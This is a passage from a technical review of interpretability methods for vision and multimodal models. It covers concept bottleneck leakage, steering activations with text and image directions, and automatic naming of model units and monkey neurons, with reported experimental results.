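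Successful corrections are also weak evidence about what a score meant before the correction, because a correction replaces the model's value with the true one and so tests how the classifier uses the true value. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga applied the penalty to an ordinary network, treating some of its internal units as concepts without training them to match the concept labels. Correcting these units improved the predictions, although their uncorrected values detected the concepts with an AUROC of only 0.81.

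His remaining defence is that partial explanations are useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The first claim is fair if users know that the explanation is partial. In the second, he confuses explaining the prediction with explaining the right answer. A model given only "top" cannot reliably tell a shirt from a pullover, but "top" fully explains whatever it predicts, even when the prediction is wrong.

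Espinosa Zarlenga believes his argument applies most strongly to bottlenecks built on foundation models, because their concept lists are inevitably incomplete. These models are also the least able to meet his conditions, because his penalty requires true concept values, which label-free models lack, and because a cosine similarity mixes the concept with everything else in a single number.

A side channel is easier to check. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch theirs off at random during training, so that the model learns to rely on concepts where it can, and they estimate how much of its predictive power comes from the concepts and how much from the channel. With the eight clothing concepts, the channel's outputs varied widely for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts do not distinguish, but were nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts fully identify. Users can therefore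 trust the concepts as an explanation of the model's predictions for trousers, and can see that the concepts only partly explain its predictions for shirts.

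## Adding text directions inside models that read or draw images

The classifier in a concept bottleneck model has to use the concept scores, but an ordinary model can leave much of the information in its activations (the vectors it computes between input and output) unused. Detecting a concept in the activations therefore does not show that the model uses it. Intervention is a stronger test because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

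### From reading a direction to adding it

Most of these experiments use multimodal language models, which pass one sequence of image and word vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by copying information from other positions. To intervene, researchers choose a layer and some positions and add a concept direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at each of them:

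$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and all later layers work from the altered vectors. Researchers call this steering. If the output changes as the concept's name would suggest, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

Detection and steering can give very different results. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, trained probes to detect six colours in the image vectors that enter the language part of three models. They also computed a simpler direction for each colour, the average vector for shapes of that colour minus the overall average. They then took 60 photographs of coloured objects and exchanged the direction of the true colour, $A$, for that of another colour, $B$:

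$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)\,\mathbf{v}_A+(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}_A)\,\mathbf{v}_B$$

This removes the component along $\mathbf{v}_A$ and adds the same amount of $\mathbf{v}_B$. A swap succeeded if the model then named the new colour.

| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes: accuracy at detecting colours | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
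| Trained probes: successful swaps | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour averages: successful swaps | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The averages worked on photographs even though they came from drawings of plain shapes in one shade of each colour. The probes detected colours almost perfectly, but swaps made with them nearly always failed in two of the models.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's own directions for red and blue are perpendicular. Suppose also that each probe has a cosine of $c$ with the matching direction, and that the rest of the probe lies along directions that play no part in the picture. If the picture contains one unit of red, the swap leaves $1-c^2$ units of red and adds $c^2$ units of blue. Lee and colleagues measured an average angle of 61 degrees between text and image directions in CLIP-like models, which would leave 0.76 units of red and add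 0.24 of blue. Blue exceeds red only if the angle is below 45 degrees. The same probe could still detect red without error in simple drawings, where little else varies.

A flaw in the comparison is that Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on crowded scenes but took the averages from pictures of single shapes. The averages worked much worse for shapes than for colours. Attempts to change the shape of objects in photographs succeeded 20%, 1% and 26% of the time in the three models.

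### Text directions at image positions in Gemma

Savietto and colleagues' directions all came from images. Three studies of directions taken from text reached results that seem to conflict.

The negative result comes from *Did I See It or Think It?*, which used Gemma-3-27B. This model has 62 layers and represents each picture by 256 vectors. To make a text direction for each of 150 objects, the researchers gave the model the message "Tell me about" followed by the object's name. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word, part of a word or a formatting mark) and subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words. To make an image direction, they averaged the activations at the image positions for a generated picture of the object and subtracted the average over all 150 pictures. They then showed the model a plain grey picture and added one of the directions, scaled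 to a fraction of the activation's length. They told the model that an experimenter might inject a "thought" and asked it to name the main object in the picture, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought.

When the researchers added text directions at the image positions, the model never named the object, either as something in the picture or as a thought, at any layer or strength they tested. Strong text directions led it to report an unspecified injection about as often as random directions did (50% compared with 49%).

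Image directions worked far better. At layer 21, with an added vector one-fifth as long as the activation, the model reported the object as visible in 47% to 49% of trials. At layer 5, with a vector two-fifths as long as the activation, it did so in 62%. When the researchers added image directions at layer 21 to real photographs, 87% of the model's captions mentioned the added object, which was not in the photograph. No captions mentioned it when they added random directions or directions for other objects, so the effect was specific to the concept.

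Adding text directions did work at the answer positions, where the model writes its reply. At layer 37, the model correctly named the object as a thought in 35% of trials and reported it as visible in 23%, so the text directions from that layer do represent their objects. But at layers 29 and 37, even image directions had no effect at the image positions, apparently because the necessary information from the picture had already passed to the rest of the sequence.

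To locate this handover, the researchers replaced a photograph's activations with those of a grey picture from a given layer onwards. A visible object normally made the model much worse at reporting injected thoughts. Replacing the activations from layer 15 onwards removed this effect, but replacing them from layer 25 did not, so the relevant information must have left the image positions between those layers.

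They also compared the two kinds of direction by finding, for each object's image direction, the most similar of the 150 text directions. This was the same object's text direction for 4% of objects at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% by chance. Text and image directions therefore match best in layers where changing the image positions no longer has any effect.

### Text directions that steer image generation

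Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) got a much more positive result in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate both text and pictures one token at a time with the same weights. They chose eight concepts, each with two opposite ends, such as sad and happy. For the text direction, they wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", took the difference between each pair's activations at the final word, and averaged these differences. For the image direction, they edited 100 pictures towards each end and did the same with activations averaged over the image positions.

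Zeng and colleagues then added a direction to every image token as the model generated a picture. A language model compared each picture with the one the same prompt produced without steering, and judged which showed more of the concept. They averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths, then divided the text direction's average by the image direction's. They call this ratio recovery. A recovery of 100% means that the text direction steered pictures as well as the image direction did. For steering text, they instead divided the image direction's average by the text direction's. The table gives the results for UniAR's middle layers.

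| Concept | Cosine between text and image directions | Recovery, text direction steering pictures | Recovery, image direction steering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad to happy | 0.47 | 105% | 99% |
| Young to old | 0.31 | 129% | 74% |
| Clean to dirty | 0.20 | 94% | 92% |
| Peaceful to chaotic | 0.14 | 77% | 90% |
| Small to large | −0.02 | 73% | 18% |
| Far to near | 0.03 | 85% | 96% |
| Left to right | −0.02 | 7% | No usable baseline |
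| Blue to red | 0.60 | 100% | 47% |

The average recovery is 84% for pictures and 74% for text. Without left and right, the average for pictures would be 95%. The text direction for left and right hardly steered UniAR's text either, so that direction may never have captured position.

Recovery can overstate how well text directions work. For pictures, it averaged 110% in Emu3.5 and 120% in Liquid, mainly because the image directions were poor. In the middle layers of those models, image directions produced the intended change in only 44% and 43% of comparisons, compared with 83% in UniAR.

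Zeng and colleagues also chose a separate range of strengths for each kind of direction, extending just past the point where the output broke down. In UniAR, the strongest text directions were 1.5 times as long as the strongest image directions. For blue to red, where the cosine between the two directions is 0.60, the strongest text direction moves the activations 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as far along the image direction as the strongest image direction does. A text direction can therefore differ considerably from the image direction and still achieve nearly full recovery, provided that the longer vector doesn't break the model's output.

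Extra length cannot explain why the two concepts with cosines near zero still transferred. The result for size is doubtful because UniAR's text direction for size produced no shift on a second measure, which compared the pictures with reference versions edited to be smaller or larger. The language model's judgements also agreed only moderately well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the text direction for distance passed on both measures. UniAR may have more than one direction that makes things look nearer, in which case a text direction that works could fail an agreement test based on cosines.

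Zeng and colleagues told the judge to ignore everything except the named concept, so successful steering does not show that only that concept changed. In another experiment, they made a direction from pairs of English and French sentences with the same meaning and added it while UniAR generated pictures. Houses gained mansard roofs, cars became vintage models, and people looked more feminine. A direction from colloquial to formal language put people in suits and made pictures less colourful. These side effects are like a zebra probe responding to grass, and a score for the named concept alone would miss them.

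### Drawing a picture to fit a phrase

Wybitul and colleagues changed the picture instead of the activations. They started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until the activations at the image positions pointed as closely as possible in the direction of a word. They then asked GPT-5, which had no part in the adjustment, what the picture showed. This kind of optimisation can easily produce noise-like pictures that only the original model responds to. To make this less likely, they built each picture from components at many resolutions and added random shifts and noise at every step.

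They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals when told that the picture showed an animal. With the same kind of hint, it recognised about 70% of the seasons and half of the activities. The figure for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because a guess among four would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Some of the pictures, particularly those of cities and objects that GPT-5 recognised without a hint, contained the written name of the concept instead of the thing itself.

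The method can show that text and images align, but a failure doesn't show that they don't, because the optimiser may have missed a suitable picture. A success shows that some part of the text direction matches what pictures produce, but that part may be small. Suppose the text direction for "frog" has a cosine of 0.2 with the image direction for frogs, and the rest of it lies along directions that no picture can affect. The optimiser can then improve the match only by making the picture more like a frog, so it draws a frog despite the low cosine.

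Adding the same text direction to the activations gives a very different result. If the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation, it moves the activation towards frogs by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the activation's length, and almost all the rest of the vector is something no picture would produce. An image direction of the same length would move the activation by the full 0.2. Weak alignment could therefore explain both why Wybitul and colleagues' pictures were recognisable and why text directions failed at image positions in Gemma-3-27B. Testing this would require measuring how much of a text direction can be reproduced by pictures.

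### Which token the direction comes from

The three studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| | *Did I See It or Think It?* | Zeng and colleagues | Wybitul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text direction | Last token of the prompt | The concept word | The concept word |
| What the researchers changed | Activations for a picture the model reads | Activations for a picture the model generates | Pixels of a picture the model reads |
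| Concepts | 150 objects | Eight attributes | Objects, activities, emotions and others |
| Size of the models (billions of parameters) | 27 | 7, 8 and 34 | 4 (and 8 for animals) |
| Text directions worked | No | Mostly | For some concepts |

The choice of token from which the direction is taken could well explain the disagreement. Wybitul and colleagues used the word's own tokens because, in early layers, information about a concept has not yet spread to later positions. The last token of a prompt may therefore contain little about the object until later layers, but in Gemma-3-27B only the early layers matter for a picture.

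The results for the answer positions fit this explanation. In tests with 50 objects, the model never correctly identified a thought injected with a text direction at layer 21. Its best rate was 16% at layer 29 and 38% at layer 37. So there is little evidence that text directions from layer 21 or earlier represented their objects well even as text. Their failure at image positions is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch between text and images. The explanation would also account for why text and image directions agreed better in later layers of Gemma-3-27B, while Wybitul and colleagues got their most recognisable pictures from early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

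However, none of the three studies changed only the token. The failure at layer 21 could also have another cause, such as the model being unable to report a thought added that early.

The constant offset between text and image activations is unlikely to be the cause. In all three studies, the researchers subtracted either an average or the opposite end of the concept, which removes most of the offset.

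### Reading and generating

A direction added to a picture that a model is reading affects the answer only if its effect reaches other positions in time. When the model generates a picture, the direction acts at the position where the model is choosing the next token, and each altered token then influences the ones that follow. Text directions may therefore have more opportunity to take effect during generation, which is consistent with their success at Gemma-3-27B's answer positions.

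But text directions can also affect how a model reads a picture. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied PaliGemma2-10B, which reads pictures but cannot generate them. They took a direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only language model inside it, and added it at layer 20 to the image positions for a plain yellow-orange picture. As they increased the direction's strength, the model's most likely answer for the colour changed to orange and then to red.

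This was a fairly easy test, since orange is already close to red. Text directions may also work unusually well in PaliGemma2, because its image positions can attend to the words of the question. Still, the result shows that text directions can also work outside generation.

Gan and colleagues also made text directions for general topics, such as counting and spatial relationships, and tested whether these improved three models' answers about pictures. Adding the directions only at image positions changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +4.7 points on tests of 150 questions, or from one fewer correct answer to seven more. These results provide little evidence about individual concepts, because a general direction for spatial relationships does not distinguish left from right.

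A proper comparison between reading and generating images would require a single model that does both. In UniAR, for example, researchers could add the same text direction to an image the model reads and to one it generates.

### Layer and model size

The choice of layer matters within a model. In Gemma 3 4B, Wybitul and colleagues' pictures became almost unrecognisable at layers 15 and 20, and recognition partly recovered at layers 25 and 30 for animals, celebrations and cities. In roughly the same middle layers, when the researchers averaged activations over all patches, the text directions for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. The single best-matching patch still distinguished apples from oranges. InternVL 3 8B showed no such collapse when they tested it on animals, so the collapse is not a general feature of multimodal language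 models.

The choice of layer alone cannot explain why Zeng and colleagues succeeded. For concepts other than left and right, text directions in UniAR recovered an average of 93% of the image directions' effect on pictures in early layers, 95% in middle layers and 80% in late layers. The early layers were about a quarter of the way through the model. Gemma-3-27B still responds to image directions at that depth, but text directions failed at every layer tested in that model.

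Whether a layer responds also depends on the intervention. Savietto and colleagues made their successful colour swaps in Gemma 3 12B at the point where image vectors enter the language model. In Gemma-3-27B, image directions for objects had no effect at the same point. But that experiment tried to add a whole object to a grey picture, rather than change a colour in a photograph, so the difference in results need not come from the models.

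Model size is a less likely explanation, since text directions transferred in models with 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of Gemma 3 using directions made from pairs of images. At the best layer, steering made the model mention the added object in 60% of cases with 4 billion parameters and 64% with 27 billion. For emotions, the rates were 90% and 87%. The best layers for each kind of concept were also distributed similarly in the two models. But the paper did not test steering with text directions, so its results do not rule out that model size affects how well they transfer.

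### Objects and attributes

The text directions that failed in Gemma-3-27B were all for objects, while those that succeeded in Zeng and colleagues' experiments were all for attributes. The Gemma test was also harder, because the model had to name one particular object out of 150 when shown a blank picture. In Zeng and colleagues' test, an existing person or scene only had to look, for example, somewhat happier than before.

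In other experiments, attributes were not consistently easier than objects. Animals were the most reliable category in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment. In Deng and colleagues' tests of six models, the success rate at the best layer averaged 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. Colours and shapes are both attributes, yet Savietto and colleagues could swap one far more easily than the other.

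Deng and colleagues also found that steering towards an object worked in only a narrow set of layers, while steering towards an abstract concept worked in more layers. An experiment that tests only a few layers is therefore more likely to miss a layer that works when the target is an object.

The existing studies don't let us separate the effect of the type of concept from the effect of the source of the direction. Researchers have added text directions for objects at image positions only in Gemma-3-27B, and they took them all from the last token of the prompt. A better test would take directions for both objects and colours from the tokens of the word for each concept, and add them at layers 5 to 21 of the same model. If both objects and colours appeared in the model's answers, the original directions were probably the problem. If only colours appeared, the type of concept would be the more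 likely explanation. If neither appeared, but image directions for the same concepts still worked, that would be much stronger evidence that text and image directions differ in those layers.

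## Naming the units of vision systems in words

Researchers often face the reverse of the problem that text probes address. They have found a unit of a model that responds to some pictures and not others, and they want to name it. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, as long as it gives one number per picture. Large models have too many units for people to inspect, so researchers name them automatically. Many naming methods use text probes at some stage, so the probes' errors can end up in the names.

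### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name a unit in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score every picture in a large collection against every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Run the same pictures through the model under study and record the unit's activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the activations.

In effect, the method names each unit after the text probe that behaves most like it. It needs no labelled pictures and named all the units in five layers of an image classifier in four minutes. An earlier method, which relied on pictures with hand-labelled pixels, took more than four hours.

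The matching rule makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on a classifier's final layer, where each unit's true name is the category it stands for. Taking the cosine between a word's scores and the unit's activations gave the right name for only 10% of units on average, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the unit. The best rule uses only the 100 pictures that activate the unit most. Leaving out its weighting of those pictures, a word $t$ gets the score

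$$\sum_{i\in B}\log p(t\mid x_i)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of top pictures, $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability CLIP gives the word when choosing among the whole list for picture $i$, and $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the top pictures of all the units in the layer. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the rule penalises words that fit everything. This rule was right for 77% of units on average, and for 95% when the pictures came from ImageNet.

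The second term also reduces the harm from the modality gap. If a word's position in the embedding space raises its score on every picture, both terms rise and the advantage largely cancels. But the second term doesn't remove errors that depend on the picture. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It missed that a third unit responded to white backgrounds. Caption bias would produce mistakes like these. People who labelled the blue unit by hand also took it for an underwater detector, so CLIP is not the only source of such errors.

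The method can name a unit after something that none of the pictures show. When Oikarinen and Weng used a collection without dogs or birds, the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Because the pictures don't have to show the thing named, looking at them may not reveal a wrong name.

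### When the list has no word for the unit

CLIP-Dissect always returns the best word on its list, even if no word fits. It returned "music" for one early unit that human annotators couldn't interpret either. Longer lists gave better names for units in the final layer, where Oikarinen and Weng used a language model's embeddings to compare the chosen names with the true category names. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000, and was 0.97 when the list consisted of the category names themselves. Much of the error therefore came from missing words. Still, no list of single words can describe a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

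One remedy is to leave a unit unnamed when its best score is low. To choose a threshold, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators compare the names of 500 units with each unit's ten top pictures, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. The average was 0.66. The chosen threshold raised it to 0.75 and left 22% of units unnamed in one network and 30% in another. The names below the threshold still averaged 0.53, so a low score is only weak evidence against a name. A unit may also score low either because it has no simple meaning or because the list lacks the right word, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

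*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) applies a similar rule to features of an image generator. The method detects and outlines the objects in generated pictures, and gives a feature an object's name only if the outline overlaps enough with the places where the feature is active. This checks location, which CLIP-Dissect ignores, but it limits the names to objects the detector recognises.

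### Testing a name

The two evaluators saw only the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, and a name can fit those pictures without describing the unit well. For example, "animal" fits every top picture of a unit that responds only to dogs, but it is too broad.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic test of a unit's proposed name that doesn't depend on the pictures that activate the unit most. An image generator draws pictures from the name, and the test compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to ordinary control pictures. One measure is the AUROC for telling generated pictures from control pictures by the unit's activation. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. For final-layer units, true names had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names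 scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

In the second-to-last layer of six models, names from CLIP-Dissect and from INVERT, which uses labelled images, had average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.96. Names from MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. MILAN often produced names such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so some of its low scores may be due to the generator rather than the names. In one network tested at several layers, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers.

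*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that both of these measures are poor at detecting names that are too specific. The paper illustrates the general problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the name, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit. The last column shows the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

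| Name | Recall | Precision | Both ÷ either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a name fits a unit's top pictures measures only recall, which cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". Measuring only precision would also be insufficient, because it cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

Two tests checked the measures systematically, using units with known concepts and altering the labels that recorded which inputs contained the concept. The missing-labels test deleted about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. The extra-labels test doubled the number of positive labels, which imitates a name that is too general. A good measure should give the altered labels a lower score. Of 18 measures, only five reliably did so in both tests: correlation,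 cosine similarity, the F1 score, the "both ÷ either" ratio and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly 10 of 10,000 pictures, and a name fits only five of those ten. Kopf and colleagues' AUROC compares those five with the other 9,995 pictures. The five pictures the name misses count as errors, but they are so few among the 9,995 that the AUROC is still 0.9997, where a perfect name would score 1. The F1 score drops from 1 to 0.67.

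This problem is hard to avoid with generated pictures. Tests usually count all the control pictures as lacking the concept, although some may contain it, so a measure that penalized missing labels would also penalize correct names. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real ones, or having a model estimate how strongly the concept is present in every picture and correlating these estimates with the unit's activations. On units with known concepts, correlation ranked right names above wrong ones better than any other measure did, with an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for Kopf and colleagues' AUROC and 0.70 for their difference in means.

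However, the estimates often come from SigLIP's score for the name, which is itself a text probe. CLIP gives herring gulls a high score for "black wingtips" even when the wings are out of frame. If SigLIP does the same, a unit that detects herring gulls could pass the test under the name "black wingtips". The correlation test is more independent of text probes when people label the concepts.

### Proposing names and trying them out

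*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed word list with a loop that proposes and tests names. The loop starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet category names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general name based on the best three. The unit gets the highest-scoring name.

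For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, 25% of the chosen names were not on the initial list of 1,000 categories, a rough indication of how often such a list is too narrow.

The next table gives averages over six models, with 100 units from each. DnD is an earlier method that captions parts of the pictures that most activate a unit and summarises the captions. The correlations are between the units' activations and SigLIP's scores for the names.

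| | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on generated pictures | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Correlation on real pictures | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

The AUROC test favours LINE because LINE chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, which is almost what the test measures. LINE and the test also used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUROC fell but stayed above the other methods'.

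The correlations don't have this problem, and they make LINE's lead over DnD doubtful. A software fault affected DnD's results on two of the six models, but on the other four, DnD's average correlation was 0.058 and LINE's was 0.056. All the correlations are very low, so even the best names predict little about how a unit's activity varies across a whole collection.

LINE doesn't use CLIP scores to choose names, but it still depends on a model's link between words and pictures. An image generator prompted with "weightlifting" may also draw benches, mirrors and bare arms, and the unit may be responding to any of these instead. As a check, the researchers edited the named object out of some photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases, the edit failed to remove the object or added artefacts, which made the result hard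 to interpret.

The starting names can mislead the search too. LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, apparently because none of the ImageNet categories on the scoreboard pointed towards it. If a unit responds to several unrelated things, the loop may explore only one of them.

### Choosing names by contrast

Cats often sit in cardboard boxes, so a unit that detects cartons may have top pictures full of cats. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, deal with this by looking for pictures that resemble the top ones but don't activate the unit. For each of a unit's 30 top pictures, they find the most similar picture, by CLIP embedding, whose activation is below the unit's average. If $\mathbf{x}^{+}$ is the embedding of the top picture and $\mathbf{x}^{-}$ that of its partner, they compute

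$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{x}^{+}-\gamma\,(\mathbf{x}^{+}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{-})\,\mathbf{x}^{-}$$

With $\gamma=1$, this removes the component of $\mathbf{x}^{+}$ along $\mathbf{x}^{-}$. They average the results, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations, and choose the name whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the average.

For example, let the first coordinate stand for cartons and the second for cats. A cat in a carton has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6. Its partner, a cat on a sofa, has the embedding (0, 1). Subtraction with $\gamma=1$ leaves (0.6, 0), and "carton" becomes the better name. In one real case, methods that used only the top pictures named a unit "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrast method named it "spider web". Pictures of spider webs activated the unit much more strongly.

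The same partner pictures can help suggest names. When given the top pictures and their partners and asked what was present only in the top pictures, a multimodal language model produced 529 different names among 600 suggestions, compared with 390 from the top pictures alone.

The table averages the researchers' results over four models. The activation is the unit's average response to generated pictures of its name, as a percentage of its highest response to any picture in the collection. SemanticLens is the same method without the subtraction. Linear Explanations fits names to a unit's activity over its whole range instead of only to the pictures that activate it most.

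| Method | Activation, fixed list of names | Activation, with suggestions from contrast | Correlation, with suggestions from contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 36% | 40% | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Contrast method | 41% | 45% | 0.26 |

Contrast improves the activations modestly but hardly changes the correlations. Linear Explanations does best on correlation, partly because its objective resembles that test. The 200 units tested in each model were those with the highest average activity, and they may be easier to name than typical units.

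Subtraction can remove too much. The contrast method named one elephant unit "elephant tree", which is a plant. The partner pictures showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal. Suppose three coordinates represent what is particular to elephants, what all these animals share, and plants. The elephant pictures and the word "elephant" are both at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the partners are at (0, 1, 0), and "elephant tree" is at (0.7, 0, 0.71). Without subtraction, "elephant" scores 1.00 and "elephant tree" scores 0.42. With $\gamma=1$, "elephant" drops to 0.36 while "elephant tree" stays at 0.42. With $\gamma=0.5$, "elephant" scores 0.68 and is again the better name. The real method also chose "African elephant" at that setting.

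The risk is greater with medical images because they are more alike. In a model for skin lesions, the average cosine between the top pictures and their partners was 0.96, and at that similarity full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original. With suggestions from contrast, the average correlation was 0.22 for full subtraction and 0.25 for half subtraction, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. The choice of $\gamma$ therefore matters, but Bouanani and colleagues don't yet have a principled way to make it.

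### Asking the model what it sees

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) named features without using example images. They trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoders of two multimodal language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. For each feature, they gave the model a plain white image, added the feature's direction at every position in a layer of the image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image. The direction comes from the image encoder, so the method avoids the difficulty of making text directions work at image positions.

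The descriptions depended on the feature, since random directions of the same length gave much worse results. But the descriptions were less accurate than those based on top pictures. In the test with generated pictures, their AUROC was 0.68 for Gemma 3 and 0.66 for InternVL3, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 when the model was given the top pictures with the active regions highlighted. Adding the direction while the model processed the top pictures raised the AUROC to 0.84 and 0.83.

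Adding a feature's direction shows how later parts of the model use the feature, which may differ from what activates it. The tests measure only what activates the feature, so this difference may explain some of the low scores. Larger language models described the same features better, so part of the problem is probably the difficulty of putting the content into words.

The method's main advantage is that it can't describe a feature's surroundings in the top pictures instead of the feature itself. For one feature, the top pictures led the model to describe a bird perched among blossoms, while adding the direction led it to describe thin, tangled branches with berries. Among the 300 features for which the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions, 125 in each model were described as a background when the direction was added and as an animal when the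 highlighted top pictures were used. These features were selected for disagreement, so the error is less common overall.

Combining the methods reduced the number of such cases only to 116 for Gemma 3 and 117 for InternVL3. Hiding the inactive parts of the top pictures, instead of highlighting the active parts, reduced the number to 23 and 19 without adding any direction. But descriptions based on the masked pictures had a lower AUROC than those based on the highlighted ones, particularly for Gemma 3. The hidden parts evidently help the model recognise what the pictures show.

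### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

The same approach can describe biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 monkey neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. Monkeys cannot look at a million pictures in an experiment, so they used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response to any picture.

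For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons active enough at rest for a picture to suppress them, they also took the 15 with the lowest. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each picture, then condensed each set of captions into a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. An image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The researchers also shifted, rotated and resized each new picture to find the arrangement with the strongest effect, and did the same with random pictures as a control.

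The table shows how many neurons had an extreme predicted response to at least one picture. For excitation, extreme means above the 95th percentile of responses to natural pictures; for suppression, it means below the 5th.

| Area and effect | Neurons | Pictures drawn from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
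| V1, excitation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about what the neurons respond to. In V1 they mention edges, orientation and fine or coarse patterns. Neuroscientists already knew these features were important there, but nobody had told the language model to look for them. In V4 the descriptions mention combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as a glossy, eye-like form.

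The method failed to describe suppression for 43% of the V1 neurons tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that many kinds of picture may suppress a single V1 neuron, so one description can't cover them all. The image generator may also not draw orientations and spacings precisely enough.

The success with excitation in V1 may be due partly to the search over rotations and sizes, which can supply the orientation and scale that are central to what a V1 neuron detects. The control shows that the search alone is not enough, but the words may have contributed only "parallel stripes" while the search found the angle.

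The test also has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues identified in other tests based on generated pictures. A description that is too specific can pass, because its pictures activate the neuron even if many other things do too. If a neuron responds to any shiny round object, for example, the description "a glossy eye" would pass.

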